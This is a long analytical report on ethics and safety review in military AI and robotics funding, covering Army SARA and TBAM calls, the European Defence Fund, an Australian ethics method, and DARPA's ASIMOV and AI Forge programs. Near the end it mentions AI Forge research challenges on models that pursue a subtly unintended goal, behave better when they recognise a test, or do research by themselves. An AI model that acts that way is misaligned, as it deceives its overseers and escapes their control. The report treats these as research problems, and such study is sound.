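TBAM researchers have used that freedom. The 2024 call lists 15 papers, preprints and other works from the first cycle and invites new applicants to build on them. Several deal with moving under cover, including "Covert Planning against Imperfect Observers". In one approach, some robots advance while others watch over them. Another uses "viewsheds", maps of everything visible from a given point, to steer robots along routes where an observer is unlikely to see them. A third weighs the risk of being seen again from one place against the risk of being seen for the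 first time from another.

These methods are dual-use in both senses. A wildlife researcher could use them to film animals undisturbed, and a smuggler could use them to get a drone past a border patrol. The immediate danger seems small, since much of the work is theory or simulation and a working system needs much more. Still, the call does not require anyone to assess the danger of a particular paper.

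Despite this protection, the Army Research Laboratory warns TBAM applicants that, after a security review, it may require clearances for staff or facilities, extra background reports on students, or particular citizenship, a condition that DARPA rules out for fundamental research. Applicants may find this hard to reconcile with the laboratory's statement, elsewhere in the same call, that nationality and citizenship play no part in its risk assessment. SARA accepts applications from foreign organizations, but the laboratory says that citizenship may prevent a team member from attending the field trials in person.

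### Who judges the proposals, and who protects the test subjects

In both programs, reviewers rate scientific merit and relevance to the Army, the plan for collaboration, and the qualifications of the staff, and they also check the cost. SARA applicants can restrict their proposals to government reviewers, although the laboratory cautions that this may exclude other qualified experts. Government reviewers normally evaluate TBAM proposals.

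None of the criteria covers safety or misuse. SARA's first criterion refers to "cybersecurity techniques for military tactical systems", which is unrelated to forest robotics and was probably left over from another call. Both programs include a formal risk assessment, but it concerns the researchers' foreign ties.

The rules on human subjects are much stricter. Before a recipient starts any study that involves people, a Pentagon human research protection official must review the paperwork and formally approve the study, even if federal rules exempt it from full ethics review. The official has the final say on what counts as human research, whether an exemption applies and whether the researchers have judged the risk correctly. Under the 2016 supplement, the recipient could not spend money on such a study before it was approved. The Pentagon can also inspect the research and prohibit it if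 it poses unacceptable hazards.

This procedure protects study participants, such as soldiers who test a control panel. It would not necessarily cover someone who walks past a robot during a trial or encounters the finished machine later. Neither call provides for an official who must approve the work in advance on those people's behalf and can stop it.

### What SARA's metrics reward

To compare whole systems at the field trials, the Army Research Laboratory suggests five kinds of measurement:

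- how many human interactions a task needs, and how long they last
- the mean distance between interactions
- the mean time between interactions
- the robot's speed, compared with one that a person drives by remote control
- the difficulty of the terrain, judged by its obstacles

A robot scores better on the first three when it needs less human help. To some extent this is a fair test of reliability, like rating a machine by the distance it travels between breakdowns. If a robot gets stuck every 200 meters, somebody has to free it, and in combat that person may come under fire. A robot that has lost its radio link cannot signal for help.

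But the metrics also count all human involvement against the robot, whether the operator is rescuing it or answering a sensible question. Suppose two robots each cross 4 kilometers of forest. The first stops twice to consult its operator, once about a shape in the grass that might be a person and once about the depth of a stream. The second asks nothing, passes half a meter from the shape and drives through the stream, and by luck nothing goes wrong. The second robot scores better on the number of interactions and the distance between them, and probably on speed, although most people would rather be near the first.

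The counts could also give the recipient's staff who run the trials a reason to wait a little longer before stepping in when they see their robot heading for trouble. The laboratory also wants robots that can suggest alternatives to their operators when a plan fails, but if an operator has to answer, the exchange could count as an interaction and lower the score.

The call already contains a partial remedy. For robots that lose radio contact, the laboratory asks for the number of interventions and the reason for each, but for legged robots it asks only for the number relative to the difficulty of the surroundings. If every team also recorded whether the robot had asked for help or a person had taken over, the results would distinguish caution from failure with almost no extra work.

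The call includes no metric for collisions or near misses with people, or for how quickly a robot stops when ordered to. The closest metrics are error rates for the legged robots' movements and the robots' accuracy in recognizing terrain.

In a list of guiding questions, the laboratory asks applicants which command should take priority when one robot receives an update and the others do not, and whether robots that lose contact should continue with their last order. These are safety questions, since a robot that misses a recall may continue a mission its commander has canceled. The metrics for that topic, however, compare how much of a mission the robots complete with and without communications, so a team that stops and waits for instructions will do worse than one that continues.

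The trials may still be safe despite these gaps. The laboratory holds them on its own test site, and before anyone flies a drone there, it makes sure that the hardware, software and pilot meet its requirements. Applicants may also propose other metrics, such as the number of near misses, but they have to justify them, whereas the interaction counts are included from the start.

### What TBAM's metrics reward

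TBAM's suggested criteria include how long or how often an enemy can see the robots, how fast the robots finish compared with a crewed or remotely controlled system, and how many of them an enemy can disable before performance suffers. The criteria do not include a count of human interventions.

The Army later answered applicants' questions in a document that it made part of the call. Grantable's *Tactical Behaviors for Autonomous Maneuver* (2024), a page on a website for grant seekers, reproduces it. The Army said it expected each team to define its own metrics. The criterion closest to reliability was a preference for designs that could survive poor communications or the loss of a key robot, but the Army did not plan to require tests of either. The Army also suggested that robots might reasonably take more risks than soldiers to gather information.

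In the scenario, the robots detect a group that nobody has identified and whose intentions may be unclear, yet the call treats it as an adversary. The group could be farmers or friendly troops. A team could measure how often its robots mistake such groups for adversaries, but the Army's criteria do not require it. That is understandable to a degree, because this is basic research in simulation and the scenario stops before any fighting. But simulation is also the easiest place to add a few civilians and test how the robots respond.

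The laboratory may also hold back some simulated scenarios for testing, which is good practice because it shows whether a method works in situations its designers did not prepare for. Such a test could easily include a village full of civilians that the designers did not expect.

### Shared software

Both programs give recipients the Army's own robot software, which the laboratory calls the Autonomy Stack. The version for ground vehicles processes sensor data, builds maps, plans routes and breaks missions into steps. SARA recipients also receive a version for drones. They can do their early work on other software, but the laboratory expects them to build their results into the Army's software for the trials. They may replace or modify an existing component or add a new one, and should then run experiments to show better performance or a new ability.

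The Army Research Laboratory gets a permanent, royalty-free right to use the software for federal purposes, to publish it and to let others do the same. Recipients can keep their own rights, and the laboratory encourages ideas that would also bring commercial benefits. It will consider closed or proprietary designs if the applicant offers a way to move them into future Army systems.

The arrangement avoids the problem that followed DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose teams had built systems that nobody could combine. It also makes tests easier to compare. At each trial, which normally lasts a week, the laboratory and the recipients record exactly which hardware and software they used, so they can tell whether a new component caused a difference in the results.

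The main safety advantage is that one precaution can protect every project. The drone software has a failsafe for losing the radio control signal and a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross. Operators can choose whether a drone in trouble should land, return home or shut off its motors. The call lists no equivalent features for the ground software, even though the main ground vehicle can travel at 5 meters per second, or about 11 miles per hour.

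These precautions do not fit easily with the research. The geofence depends on GPS, but every project in the cycle must assume that GPS is missing or unreliable. At a test site, the Army could presumably keep GPS on for the fence and hide it from the navigation software. In the field, the fence would be least reliable in the conditions the robot is designed for. The radio failsafe raises a similar problem because the research aims to produce robots that keep operating after losing contact. The two aims are compatible, since a drone might lose its link to its commander while a safety pilot can still reach it, but somebody has to decide when a lost signal should end a mission.

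Shared software can also spread mistakes, since a fault in a common component reaches every team that uses it. The procedure for changing a component, as described in the call, includes a test for better performance but no check that the failsafes still work afterward. The Army could add this check fairly easily because all the teams bring their code to the same place before a trial. It could require the check by adding a line to the next call, without a new law or publication rule.

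### Plans for 2025 and 2026

Under the 2024 timetable, SARA's first-year awards would run from November 2024 to about October 2025, and the laboratory could then extend the best projects by up to three years. TBAM's second cycle was due to start on October 1, 2024, with a demonstration in simulation around September 2026, at the end of its first two years. The laboratory also planned a third TBAM topic for fiscal 2026 and further SARA cycles until about 2030. All these plans depended on annual funding from Congress, and such schedules can slip, as when SARA made no new awards in fiscal 2022.

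Researchers who apply under the 2026 rules also face stricter screening. In 2024 the Army could still fund a project it had rated high-risk because of a current affiliation with a listed foreign organization, if the applicant offered a good enough plan to reduce the risk. The Pentagon's March 2026 matrix largely removes that option.

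## Ethics review in European, Australian and DARPA programs

In the Army's robot programs, an official can halt a study to protect its participants, but nobody can halt one to protect people who might later encounter the finished machine. Some military sponsors have tried to add ethics review that considers those people too. The European Union wrote such review into the law that governs its defense research fund, and an Australian research center helped write a method that project teams could apply to their own work. DARPA has used ethics advisers, and in 2024 it hired contractors to find out whether anyone can measure how well a machine meets ethical standards.

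Critics often say that ethics review in these programs lends approval to military projects without having any power over them. Testing that claim requires finding out who could stop a project and whether anyone ever did.

### The European Defence Fund and its consortia

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, runs the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research and development from 2021 to 2027. The fund's budget was €7.3 billion when the Commission published its *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025). About a third is for research, and the rest is for development, which can include prototypes, testing and certification but not production.

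The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) normally requires a consortium to have at least three organizations from three different EU member states or associated countries, such as Norway. An amendment of December 2025 opened the Fund to Ukraine as well. A French drone maker, a German software company and a Polish university could apply together, provided that none controls another and no single owner controls them.

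Members must have their management in the EU or an associated country and do the work there. A foreign-controlled company can join only if its host government approves guarantees that the foreign owner cannot restrict the work, see sensitive information or take the results abroad without permission. The European rule mainly concerns who owns the company, whereas the Pentagon's screening focuses on the foreign ties of individual researchers.

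The three-member rule does not apply to studies or to projects on "disruptive" technology, meaning technology that would radically change how armies fight. In principle, a single company could therefore receive money to work alone on the projects that might most need a second opinion.

The Commission ranks proposals on six criteria, including innovation, competitiveness and Europe's independence from foreign suppliers. Ethics is a separate check, so a team gains no points for designing an unusually careful system unless the care also counts as innovation or quality.

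The regulation leaves publication to the funding agreement, which must include terms on academic papers from research projects. Finding out who could hold back the vehicle paper would require reading that agreement.

### The exclusion of autonomous weapons

The Fund cannot support technology that international law prohibits. It also cannot pay for work on lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over how they choose and attack targets in strikes against humans. It may still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

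*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for the campaign group Article 36, traces how the wording came about. The Commission's original proposal mentioned lethal strikes without human control only in its preamble. The European Parliament added a ban, which at first covered weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". The narrower final text applies only to strikes against humans where human control is not possible.

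The exclusion does not appear to cover a weapon that hunts for radar stations on its own, and it is debatable whether attacking a crewed tank counts as a strike against humans. The word "possibility" could also allow a weapon that has a setting for human control, even if an army later switches that setting off. Turek recommends that officials explain publicly how they apply the test, which would settle some of these questions.

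Even so, Turek considers the regulation the first binding international act to explicitly address autonomy in weapons. All 27 member governments voted for it, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. The exclusion applies only to EU funding, so a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

### How the Commission reviews a proposal

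The review starts with a questionnaire that applicants fill in about their own project, on topics including personal data, human participants and AI. If the project involves AI in a weapon, applicants must say which functions will be automated or autonomous and whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. For decision-support software, they must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision.

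The Commission then screens the proposal with the help of independent experts. It can clear the proposal, clear it with conditions, or withhold clearance. If it withholds clearance, the proposal goes on to a fuller ethics assessment rather than being rejected. Any conditions go into the funding agreement.

The Commission must reject a proposal that it finds ethically unacceptable. The regulation does not stop the consortium from seeking money for the project outside the Fund. The calls are annual, so the consortium could presumably also revise the proposal and apply again.

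In December 2018, Green and Socialist members of the European Parliament tried to let the Commission reject a project on ethical grounds after approving it, according to Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council*. The ethics article in the final regulation provides only for rejecting proposals. Once a project is under way, the Commission has to rely on the conditions it wrote into the agreement.

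The experts must have varied backgrounds and, in particular, recognized expertise in defense ethics. The Commission recruits them from defense ministries, universities, research institutes and the defense industry, among other places. It normally publishes the names of the experts it hires to judge proposals, but the regulation exempts this Fund. Withholding the names may protect the experts from lobbying and foreign intelligence services, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who they are.

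Emily O'Reilly looked into the experts' independence as European Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In her December 2024 *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts*, she found that the Commission relied largely on what candidates said about themselves. Of about 300 candidates, 52 had declared a possible conflict of interest. In the 2021 round, the Commission reassigned two ethics reviewers who had one.

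O'Reilly's staff examined nine of the Commission's internal notes on possible conflicts. In every case the Commission had removed the expert from at least the affected proposals, but only two notes recorded a full assessment. O'Reilly worried more about undeclared conflicts, such as a relative's interest in a proposal. The European Ombudsman's *Commission improves conflict of interest measures for experts evaluating European Defence Fund* (2025) reports that the Commission agreed in July 2025 to tighten its checks, including by asking candidates about family members.

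The experts also need a security clearance from their own government. According to the Commission's evaluation, this shrinks the pool by excluding some former defense staff who now work as freelancers. The requirement would also exclude a civilian ethicist who had never needed a clearance.

### A fighter cockpit under review

EPIIC, one of the larger AI projects to go through this process, received €75 million from the 2021 call to design cockpit systems for fighter aircraft. The plans include a virtual assistant and displays that adapt to the pilot. The pilot may also have to supervise drones from the cockpit.

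*The European Defence Fund* (Brunet, 2024), a report for the Centre Delàs, a peace research institute in Barcelona, reproduces what the Commission told the European Parliament about EPIIC. The project went through ethics screening and then a full ethics assessment. The Commission then funded it, with recommendations and conditions in the grant agreement. The Commission says it monitors whether the consortium meets them, and in particular whether the AI complies with the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI.

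Two left-wing members of the European Parliament, Marc Botenga and Özlem Demirel, had asked which tasks the aircraft would perform automatically and how pilots could keep track of the legal and ethical side of their actions during a complex fight. The Commission replied in April 2024 that pilots would always supervise the aircraft and drones under their responsibility. It did not list the automatic tasks or disclose the conditions.

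The conditions could be demanding, for example requiring the assistant to show a pilot the evidence behind a suggested target, or they could equally require little more than an annual report. The public knows that the review had some effect on the grant agreement, but not whether it changed anything in the cockpit.

A related project, EICACS, received €74.8 million to help European combat aircraft and drones work together. Its team is to write methods for developing and testing AI functions, including safety-critical ones. The Commission said that all proposals to the Fund, including EICACS, underwent an ethics review.

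### How many proposals changed or failed

The Commission reports that experts screened 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls and that six went to a full assessment. EPIIC was presumably one of the six. The Commission does not say in its summary how many proposals received conditions or what happened to the other five.

In June 2023 Demirel asked whether the Commission had ever found a project ethically unacceptable and changed, suspended or rejected it. The Commission answered that it had so far rejected none of the proposals that had received conditional clearance. The answer did not cover proposals that received no clearance. There is no public record of a refusal on ethical grounds, but according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman asks for more information on ethics rules related to European Defence*, screening outcomes are not public, so a refusal might not have become known.

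In May 2024 the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT) asked for all documents on the ethics review of 101 funded projects. ENAAT's *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund* contains the correspondence. According to Brunet, who worked with the network, the Commission treated this as a request for four general documents. It pointed to one that was already public and refused to release the other three, but its Secretariat-General released them in August after an appeal. Brunet found them to be little more than lists of treaties and references, and none was a review of an actual project.

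Brunet, who opposes the Fund altogether, calls the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise". That is too strong a description of the whole procedure, since outside experts check the answers and at least one project accepted conditions. His narrower complaint, that the experts depend heavily on what applicants choose to tell them about their own projects, is harder to dismiss. The Commission has likewise depended on what the experts tell it about their own interests. Brunet wants civilian ethics committees to examine every AI system the Fund supports.

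In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund that would also cover defense research. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal the 2021 regulation. The weapons exclusion and the ethics article would also end unless the new law contained equivalents.

### The Australian method

Trusted Autonomous Systems was a research center in Brisbane that brought companies, universities and government scientists together on defense projects. Kate Devitt and Jason Scholz of the center wrote *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* with Michael Gan of the Royal Australian Air Force and Robert Bolia, a government defense scientist. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence, published it.

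The method sorts ethical problems under five headings, or "facets", each with a question:

- Responsibility: who is responsible for the AI?
- Governance: how do people control it?
- Trust: how can people trust it?
- Law: how can people use it lawfully?
- Traceability: how does the system record its actions?

Three tools help a project team answer these questions. The first is a checklist of six items. The second is a risk matrix, in which the team lists the risks it has found in each activity and how it proposes to deal with them. The third is a Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), for larger programs whose ethical risk is above a certain threshold. The contractor writes the LEAPP, and it becomes part of the project's documents.

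### One system through the method

Suppose a company is building software that labels vehicles in drone images and advises an officer on what to do about them. The table lists condensed versions of the six checklist items from the Defence Science and Technology Group's short guide, with answers the company might give.

| Checklist item | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Military context | Soldiers are watching a road that civilians also use |
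| Decisions the AI supports | Which vehicles to ignore, stop or report as possible targets |
| Work with human operators, and protection against misuse | The officer sees the image behind each label and makes the decision; the software will not track private cars from day to day |
| Frameworks | The law of armed conflict and the force's rules of engagement |
| Subject matter experts | Military lawyers, medics and soldiers who have run checkpoints |
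| Verification and validation | Tests on muddy, damaged and deliberately disguised vehicles |

In the risk matrix, the company might then list the risk that the software will label an ambulance as a troop carrier. This is a legal problem because ambulances have legal protection, and a trust problem because an officer who has seen 50 correct labels may not question the next one. The company could respond by adding local ambulances to the test images and showing a second possible label whenever the first has a low confidence score. For traceability, it could store each image with the label and the officer's decision. If the overall risk was high enough, the company would also write the LEAPP.

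The third checklist item covers misuse, which the Army's criteria for judging SARA and TBAM proposals leave out. The last item would make the vehicle paper's findings useful in practice, because a tester needs to know which disguises work.

The Defence Science and Technology Group carried out a real exercise of this kind on a planned tactical command-and-control system, software that would help officers direct operations in the field. The group worked through the five facets and seven hypothetical situations. One of its conclusions was that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the most helpful to the person deciding, and that a less efficient one may be better if it fits the way people ought to make the decision. In the example, that could mean choosing software that takes a little longer but shows the officer both possible labels. SARA's metrics, which reward speed and few human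 interactions, would encourage the opposite choice.

The group also found that more research was needed on what information people require to judge well and how to get it to them quickly. It reached these conclusions before anyone had built the system, when the design was still easy to change.

### Whether anyone had to use it

Projects did not have to follow the method. iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* reported that the method was not official policy and that its publishers wanted more research and consultation. The Defence Science and Technology Group cautioned that the method's content came from a single workshop and did not cover every ethical question about AI.

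The LEAPP was the part most likely to become binding. It was drafted as a "data item descriptor", a standard form that specifies a document the contractor must deliver. If a Defence purchasing officer put the form into a contract, the company would have to write the plan. The officer would still decide whether to include it, and a duty to write a plan is weaker than a duty to have an outsider approve it.

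At least one company used the method voluntarily. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, describe its use on Athena AI, a system developed in an industry-led project with government money. The authors came from the center, the company and the University of Queensland's law school. They knew the project well, but several had an interest in its success.

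The center left behind mainly written material: the method, its short guide and the worked cases, which the government's defense scientists published. Any team can get the checklist for free, but the center's staff, who could explain it and persuade project managers to try it, are harder to replace.

### DARPA's advisers on ethics

DARPA's approach grew out of the study of "ethical, legal and societal implications", or ELSI. The term comes from the Human Genome Project, which set aside part of its budget to study these questions. DARPA later commissioned a study of how the idea might apply to military technology from the National Academies, which published *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* in 2014.

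The National Academies committee recommended that agencies make someone accountable for these issues, screen proposed projects, and look more closely at any that raised concerns. It advised them to keep monitoring projects after work began, because nobody can foresee every use of a new technology. It also advised them to consult the public where appropriate and to review the whole procedure periodically.

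The first two steps resemble the European procedure. The third goes further than checking whether a consortium has met conditions set at the start, because it allows for problems nobody had foreseen. But these were recommendations, and DARPA could choose which to follow.

DARPA has since brought ELSI advisers into some of its programs and created a post for a visiting scholar in the subject, first held by the law professor Rebecca Crootof. Advisers can be most useful while the program manager is still drafting the call for proposals. If one asks at that stage how a robot will recognize a civilian, the answer can become a requirement for every applicant. The European experts, by contrast, first see a project after the consortium has designed it.

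An adviser still has to persuade the manager, who can choose not to act on the advice. These conversations also leave outsiders little to check. If an adviser talked DARPA out of a program before it was announced, the public would probably never hear of it.

### ASIMOV

DARPA's ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is meant to replace some of this judgment with measurement. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the program aims to measure "objectively and quantitatively" how ethically difficult a future use of autonomy would be and how ready a given system is to handle it.

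Suppose a drone has to follow a truck along an empty desert road. The ethical difficulty is low, but it rises if the truck parks beside a clinic, even though the drone, the truck and the orders are the same. A drone might be ready for the first situation and unfit for the second, and a commander with reliable scores for both would know when to keep it on the ground.

DARPA asked researchers in its call for proposals to break ethical values down into parts that a tester can examine, and to develop ways of scoring them. It also asked for a prototype system for running the evaluations. ExecutiveGov reported that the intended users are people who test military systems during development and before service.

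In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the planned benchmarks to technology readiness levels, a widely used scale for how close a technology is to working in practice. He describes a program of two phases lasting 24 months.

DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing to* reports that one, worth $8 million, went to CoVar, a Virginia company. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) announced that another went to academics at Arizona State and the University of New South Wales. Funding seven approaches was sensible because there is no agreed way to measure ethical readiness, and a single contractor might have built its scale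 on one contestable theory.

Keller lists the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which call for it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some of these are easier to test than others. A tester can measure reliability by counting errors, and can check part of governability by ordering the machine to stop and timing how long it takes. It is much less clear how to score a drone on being equitable. Responsibility may not be a property of the drone at all, since it depends on the people who send it out.

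Readiness levels are also an imperfect model for an ethics benchmark. Engineers can usually agree on whether a radio worked in the rain, but two officers who watch a drone follow a truck to a clinic may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it should have turned back. The contractor who writes the benchmark has to decide in advance which judgment counts as correct, and the final score may not show that the judgment was disputed.

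ASIMOV is still worth trying. The Army probably chose SARA's metrics partly because they are easy to count. If ASIMOV produced a usable measure of how a robot behaves around people, the Army could add it to those metrics, and a robot might then gain points for stopping to ask about a shape in the grass.

Two years after the awards, DARPA does not appear to have published scores for any system or named a program that must use the benchmarks. So it is too early to say whether the measurements work, or whether different contractors would give the same drone similar scores.

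### Who could stop a project

The European Commission has the clearest power to block a project on ethical grounds. It must refuse to fund a proposal that it finds ethically unacceptable, and its experts review the proposal before anyone signs an agreement. The Australian method gave no reviewer a veto, although the Department of Defence could cancel a contract with or without the method, as any customer could. At DARPA, program managers and the agency's leaders make the decision and are not bound by their advisers' recommendations. There is no publicly known case of anyone stopping a project on ethical grounds in any of the three.

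The charge is therefore right about the lack of power in Australia and at DARPA. But the Australian method also lent little approval, since no official certified the result. The risk was that a company would advertise its own completed checklist as if it had been officially certified. ASIMOV could lend much more approval, because "passed the ethics benchmark" sounds like a fact about a weapon, even if it means only that the weapon did well in the situations the testers had thought of. But a published pass mark would also give a tester firmer grounds for objecting than general unease.

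Critics of the European Fund have to argue that the Commission does not use its power to refuse projects, and the lack of known refusals is weak evidence for that. Consortia know about the weapons exclusion before they apply, so they may never submit the worst proposals. Reviewers may also prefer to fix a project by attaching conditions, or may be reluctant to block work that several governments want, particularly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The published figures are consistent with any of these explanations.

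Review can sometimes work even when the reviewer has no veto, as it seems to have done for a time between the NSA and cryptographers. When the possible harm is severe, as in hazard review of dangerous biology, a sponsor may reasonably want a reviewer who can reject the work outright.

The Commission could answer much of the criticism without revealing military secrets. It already counts its screenings and full assessments. It could also publish how many proposals received conditions, what kinds of conditions they were, and how the six full assessments ended, without naming any projects.

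## AI Forge: a military consortium for AI safety research

In June 2026 DARPA announced AI Forge, a program that covers a wider range of safety problems than ASIMOV. It is meant to fund university research on whether people can understand, control and defend the most capable AI models. DARPA leads it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), and both work closely with the government's AI standards center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the launch and is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

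Safety is the subject of AI Forge's research, whereas in the Army's alliances it was at most a side condition on research into something else. AI Forge's sponsors can therefore shape safety norms through the questions they choose to fund.

### From the AI Action Plan to a list of problems

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability (making an AI system's behavior understandable to people), control (getting the system to reliably do what people intend), and adversarial robustness (keeping it working properly under attack).

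A few weeks earlier, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) had already called for research on evaluating unexpected AI behavior, securing AI hardware and preparing for a world with many AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than fifteen defense and intelligence bodies. They agreed on a list of problems, which DARPA published on June 1 as 15 "Critical AI Challenges". According to *AI Forge*, the DARPA report that contains the list, the challenges also draw on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. DARPA does not name the companies or mention any university researchers at the workshop, although universities are to lead all the projects.

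DARPA justifies the program by arguing that military users need AI they can trust in life-or-death situations, and that companies neglect the necessary research because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Matthew Marge, the program manager, told a conference in August that the market would not solve the problem "organically" (Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*). This argument is truer of some problems than of others. Few civilian customers need an AI agent that can keep information at different classification levels apart, but banks and the companies that sell AI also need it to resist manipulation.

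Along with the list, DARPA issued a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which gave universities three weeks to describe what they could do. Each university had to send a single response authorized by a senior official, and DARPA refused to read submissions from individual professors. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) asked the university's researchers for material six days before the federal deadline.

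DARPA received nearly 130 responses. GovSignals, the company that operates the consortium's website, says in *About AI Forge* that 129 institutions now participate. They include MIT and the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, which both resisted government conditions on cryptography research in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

### Who runs the forum

A Governing Council, with DARPA as lead and NSF as co-lead, chooses the projects. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the solicitations and signs the subcontracts. In Marge's chart of the program, the frontier AI companies form a scientific advisory board, and a second board represents national security users.

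The companies are to supply computing power and credits for using their models. In return they apparently get early releases of software, shared intellectual property and a chance to meet possible recruits. The chart also lists "project selection", apparently as one of the advisers' tasks, but GovSignals describes selection as the council's job. The companies may therefore advise on who gets funding without having a vote.

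GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, 11 of which are defense or intelligence bodies, including Cyber Command and the special operations command. The two civilian sponsors are NSF and the standards center. According to NIST, the center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. Although it isn't a regulator, the center could use AI Forge's results in these agreements and evaluations, and in the voluntary standards it helps industry write.

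### One proposal, from abstract to demonstration

Suppose a university team wants to follow up the vehicle paper with adversarial robustness research, studying why certain images fool a recognition system and how to make the system harder to fool. The university first joins the forum, which doesn't require an existing federal contract, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. Riverside Research then posts a solicitation to the members.

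The team writes an abstract of up to five pages on one of the challenges. It attaches résumés for the key people, a cost estimate and a letter of endorsement from the university's administration. A university may submit only one abstract per cycle. If two departments each send one, Riverside evaluates whichever valid abstract arrives first, so the administration has good reason to choose between its researchers beforehand.

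Riverside forwards the abstracts to the Governing Council, which invites some teams to a Pitch Day. The principal investigator or a co-investigator must present, preferably in person, and the university generally pays for the trip. The council then selects the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each. Each team has 12 months to do the work before demonstrating its results to the council.

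DARPA wants subcontracts signed quickly. In June it asked universities whether they had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection. It asked those that had not to name the terms that usually delayed signing, and gave publication restrictions and intellectual property rights as examples.

Subcontracts are unusual for a program that promises open academic research, since DARPA says it mainly uses cooperative agreements for such work. AI Forge teams should be exempt from the approval rule in the standard disclosure clause if officials have certified their work as fundamental research, but they would need to check their own subcontract. GovSignals' answers to applicants include no rule on papers, but they do include a duty to protect "Federal Contract Information", meaning contract material not intended for the public. For a university project, this may cover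 little more than budgets and correspondence.

GovSignals describes no step that checks for misuse, though the council could still raise the issue when it picks the winners or watches the demonstrations. A study of why images fool a recognition system could easily produce better ways to fool one, and nobody's stated task is to ask who else might use them.

### Money, licenses and the missing laboratories

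In June DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million, or more. For the first cycle, the forum capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. Teams list their computing needs separately, and cloud computing costs do not count toward the main budget total. Experiments on the largest models could otherwise use up a small grant quickly.

DARPA anticipated "several" awards a year. Ten awards at the first-cycle cap of $1.5 million would cost $15 million, as much as the Air Force planned to invest each year in its AI program with MIT alone. Most of the 129 institutions will probably receive no award in any given cycle. The principal investigator must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. A one-year project is short for a doctoral student, who may need that long to learn the field.

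The sponsors expect teams to release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0. DARPA told universities that could not accept shared intellectual property not to respond. The request for information described sharing results "among AI Forge forum participants", preferably through open-source licensing, so a team might conceivably satisfy the sponsors by sharing only with members. This wording is looser than that of the AI Cyber Challenge, in which DARPA required public release.

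A permissive license also lets a company build the results into a closed product without giving anything back. For most safety research this is a benefit, because a method that makes models more reliable does more good if several companies adopt it. The benefit is less clear for software that attacks models to test them.

Contractor laboratories may not take part, even as subcontractors. Carnegie Mellon University and MIT are eligible, but Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory are not. National laboratories and federal agencies are also excluded, though military academies such as West Point may join. In its June request, DARPA had asked universities to describe agreements with university affiliated research centers that could help with very large computations, so the exclusion was something of a reversal. GovSignals gives no reason for it.

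The exclusion keeps the boundary between open and restricted research clearer than it is in MIT's program with the Air Force. But it also keeps out many of the engineers who know how military systems behave in use.

### What the sponsors want to know

The sponsors promised to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that the second list is quite different from the first.

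| Area | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 challenges, including tracing failures that develop slowly over a long task | 2: predicting failures early, and establishing what caused them |
| Control | 5, including records of where a system's parts came from | 3: keeping agents within authorized limits, keeping them steerable when goals change, and controlling AI that does research by itself |
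| Adversarial robustness | 5, including resistance to corrupted training data | 2: withstanding attackers who adapt, and recovering after an attack |
| Assurance | Not a separate area | 2: checking scientific results that exceed human expertise, and justifying trust in a system over time |

The new area, assurance, partly regroups topics from the first list. That list included scientific results beyond human expertise in its interpretability area and evidence of a system's fitness for a mission in its control area. Research by autonomous AI, previously an example within one challenge, is now a separate challenge. This change may be partly explained by Marge's August slides, which used the term "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI helps to build better AI, for two models released that February.

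Much of the first list would be familiar to researchers who have never worked with the military. DARPA worries about explanations that sound convincing but do not reflect what the model did, models that learn a slightly different goal from the one their designers intended, and models that behave better when they recognize a test.

DARPA also wants models that can detect the limits of their own competence and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high. If an AI Forge team built that behavior into a robot controller, the robot would do worse in SARA's field trials unless the Army changed the scoring.

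Some of the questions presuppose an answer. One first-cycle challenge concerned continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. An adversary could gradually corrupt such a system by feeding it bad data. DARPA writes that its challenge "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A team can study how to reduce the danger, but it would be arguing against its sponsor if it concluded that the military should not use such systems at all. Continual learning has no heading of its own in the second list, and the sponsors have not said whether they changed their minds.

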